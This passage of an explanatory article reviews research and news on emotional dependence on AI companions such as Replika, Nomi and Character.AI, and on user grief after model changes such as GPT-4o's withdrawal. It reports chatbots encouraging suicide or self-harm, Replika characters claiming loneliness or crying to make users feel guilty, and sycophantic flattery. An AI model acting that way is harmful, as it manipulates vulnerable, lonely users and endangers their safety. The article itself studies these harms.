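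Sotala accepts that some needs require a human, and expects people to notice when a chatbot leaves those needs unmet because they will feel unsatisfied. Dissatisfaction may be a good enough signal for loneliness, where the user can feel what is missing. It is less reliable when someone needs to hear that they are wrong or in danger, because a sympathetic reply can be satisfying and still be bad advice.

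### Nomi and the chatbot's "thoughts"

In February 2025 MIT Technology Review reported that a character on the rival app Nomi had encouraged a user, Al Nowatzki, to kill himself. Nowatzki was testing the chatbot and was not suicidal. When he reported the conversation, the company replied that it took suicide seriously but did not want to censor the AI's "language and thoughts".

Nomi's defence used the word "censorship", which means a wrong done to someone who has something to say. The company was therefore speaking of its product as though it had a mind whose freedom needed protection. This shifted the blame back to the character, which cannot be held responsible, whereas the woman who forgave her Replika had shifted it to the people who programmed it.

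The company also argued that blocking certain words would itself cause harm. This argument has some merit, since a person who mentions suicide and receives a stock refusal may feel rejected. In 2023 many Replika users resented the corporate-sounding scripts that interrupted their conversations. But a company can train a chatbot to talk about suicide without encouraging it, and can test that training before it sells the product.

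## Do users come to depend on Replika, and does it harm them?

Some users come to depend on Replika, but nobody knows how many. The app has comforted lonely people, including some who were suicidal, and has badly distressed others.

### Attachment, heavy use and dependence

Someone can use Replika for hours every day, and be attached enough to miss it, without being emotionally dependent on it. Psychologists also define attachment more strictly than most people do in everyday speech. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of people's bonds with robots and chatbots. The reviewers accepted that these bonds can mean a great deal to people, but concluded that the studies had not shown true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. Better studies might still find either.

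### Users who feel that Replika needs them

Laestadius and four colleagues took the idea of emotional dependence from research on human couples and applied it to Replika. In April 2021 they searched the app's main Reddit forum for posts containing words such as "lonely", "depressed", "panic attack" and "suicidal". Removing duplicates and irrelevant posts left 582 posts by 500 users, the earliest from June 2017.

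Many of these users had turned to Replika because they were lonely or unwell, and some had nobody else to talk to. Replika comforted them but also asked for comfort, saying that it was lonely, had missed them, or had troubles of its own. Some users came to treat it as having needs that they had to meet, which the researchers call role-taking. One user felt guilty about not talking to the character enough and imagined her waiting by her phone. Another told a Replika that they planned to delete it, and it "began to cry". The user deleted it anyway, then asked the forum how to deal with the guilt.

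Role-taking makes this kind of dependence different from a social media habit, because users may keep talking to Replika out of worry that it would be lonely without them. A daily time limit might help someone who scrolls through Instagram too much, but it could make a Replika user feel worse, because cutting down feels like neglecting someone. Laestadius and colleagues therefore suggest that treatment should borrow from work on unhealthy relationships.

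The posts describe serious harm. Some users shared screenshots in which Replika encouraged suicide or self-harm. Others had Replikas that said they were depressed. One user felt "extreme guilt" for having "raised" a depressed Replika but could not delete it because it was their best friend. When Luka moved some free features into the paid plan in late 2020, several users who couldn't afford it said they were struggling, and some mentioned self-harm or suicide.

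Users on the same forum also reported strong benefits. Several suicidal users said talking to Replika had helped them a lot, and one called it a "lifeline". They usually credited the companionship rather than the app's mental health exercises. Lonely users generally said they had been lonely before they downloaded the app.

Harmful experiences appeared in 218 posts and positive ones in 144, but these counts don't show whether Replika harms more people than it helps, because the search terms picked out people in distress. The forum had about 36,800 members in late 2021, while the app had more than 10 million users by 2022. Most posts also captured a single moment, so the researchers could not follow how dependence developed. The study is good evidence that dependence and role-taking occur, but not of how common they are among ordinary users.

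### The 2023 update as a natural experiment

The removal of erotic role-play in February 2023 changed Replika for many users at once, which gave researchers a natural experiment. In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) collected 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023, 3,072 written before 3 February and 9,721 afterwards.

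Software classified the mood of each post. Before the update, there were 24 positive and 23 negative posts a day. Afterwards there were 60 positive and 141 negative, and many of the seemingly joyful posts were sarcastic or nostalgic. The researchers found no similar rise in the negative share in the same weeks of 2022 or after a different Replika update in June 2023.

Posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 to 63. Their share of posts increased fivefold, from 0.13% to 0.65%, but was still small. Far more posts, 321, mentioned refunds.

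The comparisons with other dates leave little doubt that the update caused the outcry, but they don't show that it made people ill. The study counted posts rather than following individuals, so part of the rise could have come from people who rarely posted until they were upset. Moderators had also put up links to suicide helplines, which may have led more people to discuss suicide. A list of words also can't be used to diagnose anyone. The researchers read 100 posts about serious problems such as depression and found that 34 explicitly described mental health struggles. In 32 of these, the user blamed the changes to Replika.

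De Freitas and colleagues also asked 101 Replika users from Reddit to rate their relationships. On average, they felt closer to their Replika than to a close friend and were more satisfied with it, but they rated a close family member higher still. These users felt no closer to their colleagues than to apps and brands, so they were probably more withdrawn than most people.

In another survey, 120 users imagined losing various things for ever and rated how much they would mourn each one, from 0 to 100. The ratings were 64 for their Replika, 47 for a favourite brand and 75 for a pet. They expected losing a favourite app to disappoint them about as much as losing Replika, so Replika stood out more for the grief they expected than for the disappointment.

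To test causation more directly, the researchers randomly assigned 320 users of various companion apps to imagine different updates. In some versions the companion turned cold and rejected the user, and in some the company let users go back to the old companion. The table gives the average mourning that participants expected, out of 100.

| Imagined update | No way back | Old companion available |
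|---|---|---|
| Companion stays the same | 8 | 16 |
| Companion turns cold | 51 | 39 |

Being able to return to the earlier version reduced the mourning, but most of it remained. In a further experiment, people expected to mourn more even when the update was an improvement, one that let their companion talk to 8,000 other users at once and be in love with 600 of them. These experiments support the claim that a change in personality causes the grief, but people are not always good at predicting how they will feel.

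### Users who say Replika helped them

Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024) provide the best-known evidence of benefit in *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*. In late 2021 they surveyed 1,006 students who had used Replika for more than a month. They emailed people picked at random from a list of the app's users and paid each participant $20, so the sample is less skewed towards enthusiasts and complainers than one taken from Reddit.

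On a standard questionnaire, 90% of the students were lonely, and 43% were severely or very severely so. About 63% described at least one benefit, such as having someone to talk to or coping better with stress. Thirty students, or 3%, said, without being asked, that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide.

If even a few of those thirty were right, the app did something very valuable. But the survey had no comparison group, and Maples and colleagues warn that selection bias limits its conclusions. Students who tried Replika and hated it would mostly have left within the first month, so the survey missed them. Replika also referred users to crisis lines when they typed words related to suicide, and the survey could not separate the effect of those referrals from the effect of companionship.

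Among the surveyed students other than the thirty, 23% said Replika had encouraged their relationships with people, 8% said it had displaced them, and the rest didn't report either effect. This counts against the idea that companion apps usually isolate their users. However, people may not notice that they are drifting away from their friends, especially over a few months.

### Warmth and control

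A Replika can comfort its user and still leave them feeling insecure, because the company can change it at any time. Abboud, Pitardi and Marriott (2026), in *Feeling Vulnerable With My AI Companion*, studied this conflict in 1,131 online posts and a survey of 610 people. Kuletskaya (2026), in *«Близость по запросу»* ("Intimacy on demand"), reports that the posts were Reddit discussions of Replika and that the survey respondents were Americans who talked to its characters.

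Kuletskaya, describing a paper by Abboud and colleagues, reports that users who found their companion more caring rated their own wellbeing higher but also worried more that they could not control the relationship. In the paper itself, Abboud and colleagues give a slightly different account. They linked a companion's warmth and constant availability to lower feelings of vulnerability and higher wellbeing. They linked greater vulnerability and lower wellbeing to the AI's emotional abilities and the company's control, both of which made users feel they had less power in the relationship.

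This suggests that dependence on a companion is not always bad for people. It also means a company might reduce the harm by giving users more say over changes, without making the character colder. But happier people may describe their companions as warmer, and a survey of this kind can't rule that out.

### Signs of overreliance in real conversations

Researchers rarely see users' private conversations with AI companions. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) read 114 Character.AI and Replika conversation histories donated by 110 adults, excluding those that were purely role-played stories. They distinguish reliance, which means turning to an AI for emotional support, from overreliance, which is compulsive, crowds out other people or weakens the user's own judgement. They count harm separately.

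At least one behaviour related to overreliance appeared in 63.2% of the histories, and harm linked to the chatbot appeared in 12 (10.5%). The first figure is less alarming than it sounds because it includes using the apps as intended. The most widespread behaviour was treating the chatbot as a genuine companion, and telling it about one's private life was also common. Only five histories contained claims that the chatbot was uniquely able to meet the user's needs, and only one showed a user returning compulsively. Five people's histories contained about 60% of all the messages the researchers marked, so the problem may be concentrated in a small group.

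Some of the harm resembled what users had described on Reddit years earlier. One woman felt guilty for not spending enough time with her AI partner, which she also credited with keeping her alive. A man told Replika that his wife had cheated on him, and it asked for his name. He was heartbroken and felt it wasn't listening.

The 10.5% comes from chats that people chose to donate, and the researchers could count only harm that showed up in those chats, so it is not the rate of harm among all users. Dependence can also take months to develop, but of the 63 people whose files had usable dates, half had chat histories spanning only a few hours.

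### Companionship on Character.AI

Many people use Character.AI for entertainment, which makes its users a useful comparison with Replika's. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 US adults who used Character.AI, 237 of whom shared their chats. Only 11.8% named companionship as their main reason for using the app, but 51% described their chatbot with words such as "friend" or "romantic partner".

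People who used Character.AI more intensively reported higher wellbeing overall. But those who used it mainly for companionship reported lower wellbeing, and the gap was wider among those who used it intensively or confided in it a lot. The coefficient for companionship was −0.48 (95% confidence interval −0.70 to −0.25), so the association is unlikely to be due to chance. Hours of use are therefore a poor measure of harm, because someone could spend the same two hours on an adventure story or on their only conversation of the day.

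Using the app for company may lower people's wellbeing, or unhappy people may seek it out. People with fewer friends and relatives were slightly more likely to use it for company. In an article about the study, Stanford (2026) describes a possible cycle in which isolated people turn to AI companions, see even less of other people and become lonelier.

Some evidence supports such a circle. *do ai companions make loneliness worse?* (Moen, 2026), an article on a wellbeing app's website, describes a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults. People who used social chatbots more tended to become lonelier, and lonelier people tended to use them more. But in short experiments, a companion chatbot relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a person did. Replika might therefore relieve a user's loneliness in the short term and still make it worse over a year.

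### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

People can also grieve for a general-purpose assistant. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT and removed most users' access to the older model. Users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events* reports that a study of 1,482 posts from the campaign found users mourning the model much as people mourn a friend who has died. OpenAI later scheduled GPT-4o's final shutdown for 13 February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that in the days before the shutdown date, some users were trying to build their own copies by training a model on GPT-4o's replies.

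De Freitas compared this change with Replika's in a later paper, which Boles (2026) describes in *Chatbot attachment issues*. The team analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each update. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. Among posts that expressed the loss of an attachment, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health. These shares are far higher than the 0.65% in the earlier study because they include only posts that expressed such a loss.

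The stronger reaction among Replika users fits the app's focus on intimacy. But OpenAI announced its change in advance and Luka did not, which might also explain part of the difference. In both cases, people who post on Reddit are probably keener than most users.

In March 2025, before it withdrew GPT-4o, OpenAI published a study with the MIT Media Lab on emotional use of ChatGPT. Al Jazeera's *Women with AI ‘boyfriends’ mourn lost love after ‘cold’ ChatGPT upgrade* reports the study's finding that people who used ChatGPT heavily for support and companionship tended to be lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. This too is a correlation, and lonely people may have chosen to use ChatGPT more.

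### What does a company owe attached users when it changes a model?

GPT-5 was less sycophantic than the model it replaced, and some users missed the warmth that went with the flattery. A company that fixes harmful behaviour in its chatbot may therefore hurt the users most attached to the chatbot. It could warn them, explain what will change, and find out beforehand whether they will still recognise their companion. It can't be obliged to keep the character unchanged, since that would mean leaving dangerous replies in place.

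De Freitas and colleagues suggest keeping old versions so that users can return to them. Luka did something similar in March 2023, when it restored erotic role-play for existing users. Kuyda said the only way to make up for their loss was to "give them their partners back exactly the way they were". This was a reasonable remedy for adults who had lost a feature they valued, but it would be a poor one if the old version had been encouraging users to harm themselves.

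Hoping to get a companion back can also prolong the distress. *What Happens When an AI Companion "Dies"?*, a forum post about an MIT Media Lab paper, describes users who believe their companion still exists behind the change and get stuck trying to restore its old personality from saved chats. If a change is permanent, the company should say so clearly.

Companies could also prevent some of the dependence. Replika has no needs, as Laestadius and colleagues point out, so Luka could stop its characters from saying that they suffer when users are away. The researchers are unsure how far a company can make a companion less human without losing the comfort it gives. Removing the pleas for attention seems a good place to start, because a character can ask about someone's day without claiming to have been alone.

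None of this helps much when a company closes. Nguyen and colleagues cite research in which some users of Soulmate, a companion app that shut down, reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping. A failing company may be unable to afford to keep its models running, so companies should be careful about what they promise while they are doing well. Luka has sold lifetime subscriptions to Replika for $299.99, but it can't guarantee that the app will last for a subscriber's lifetime.
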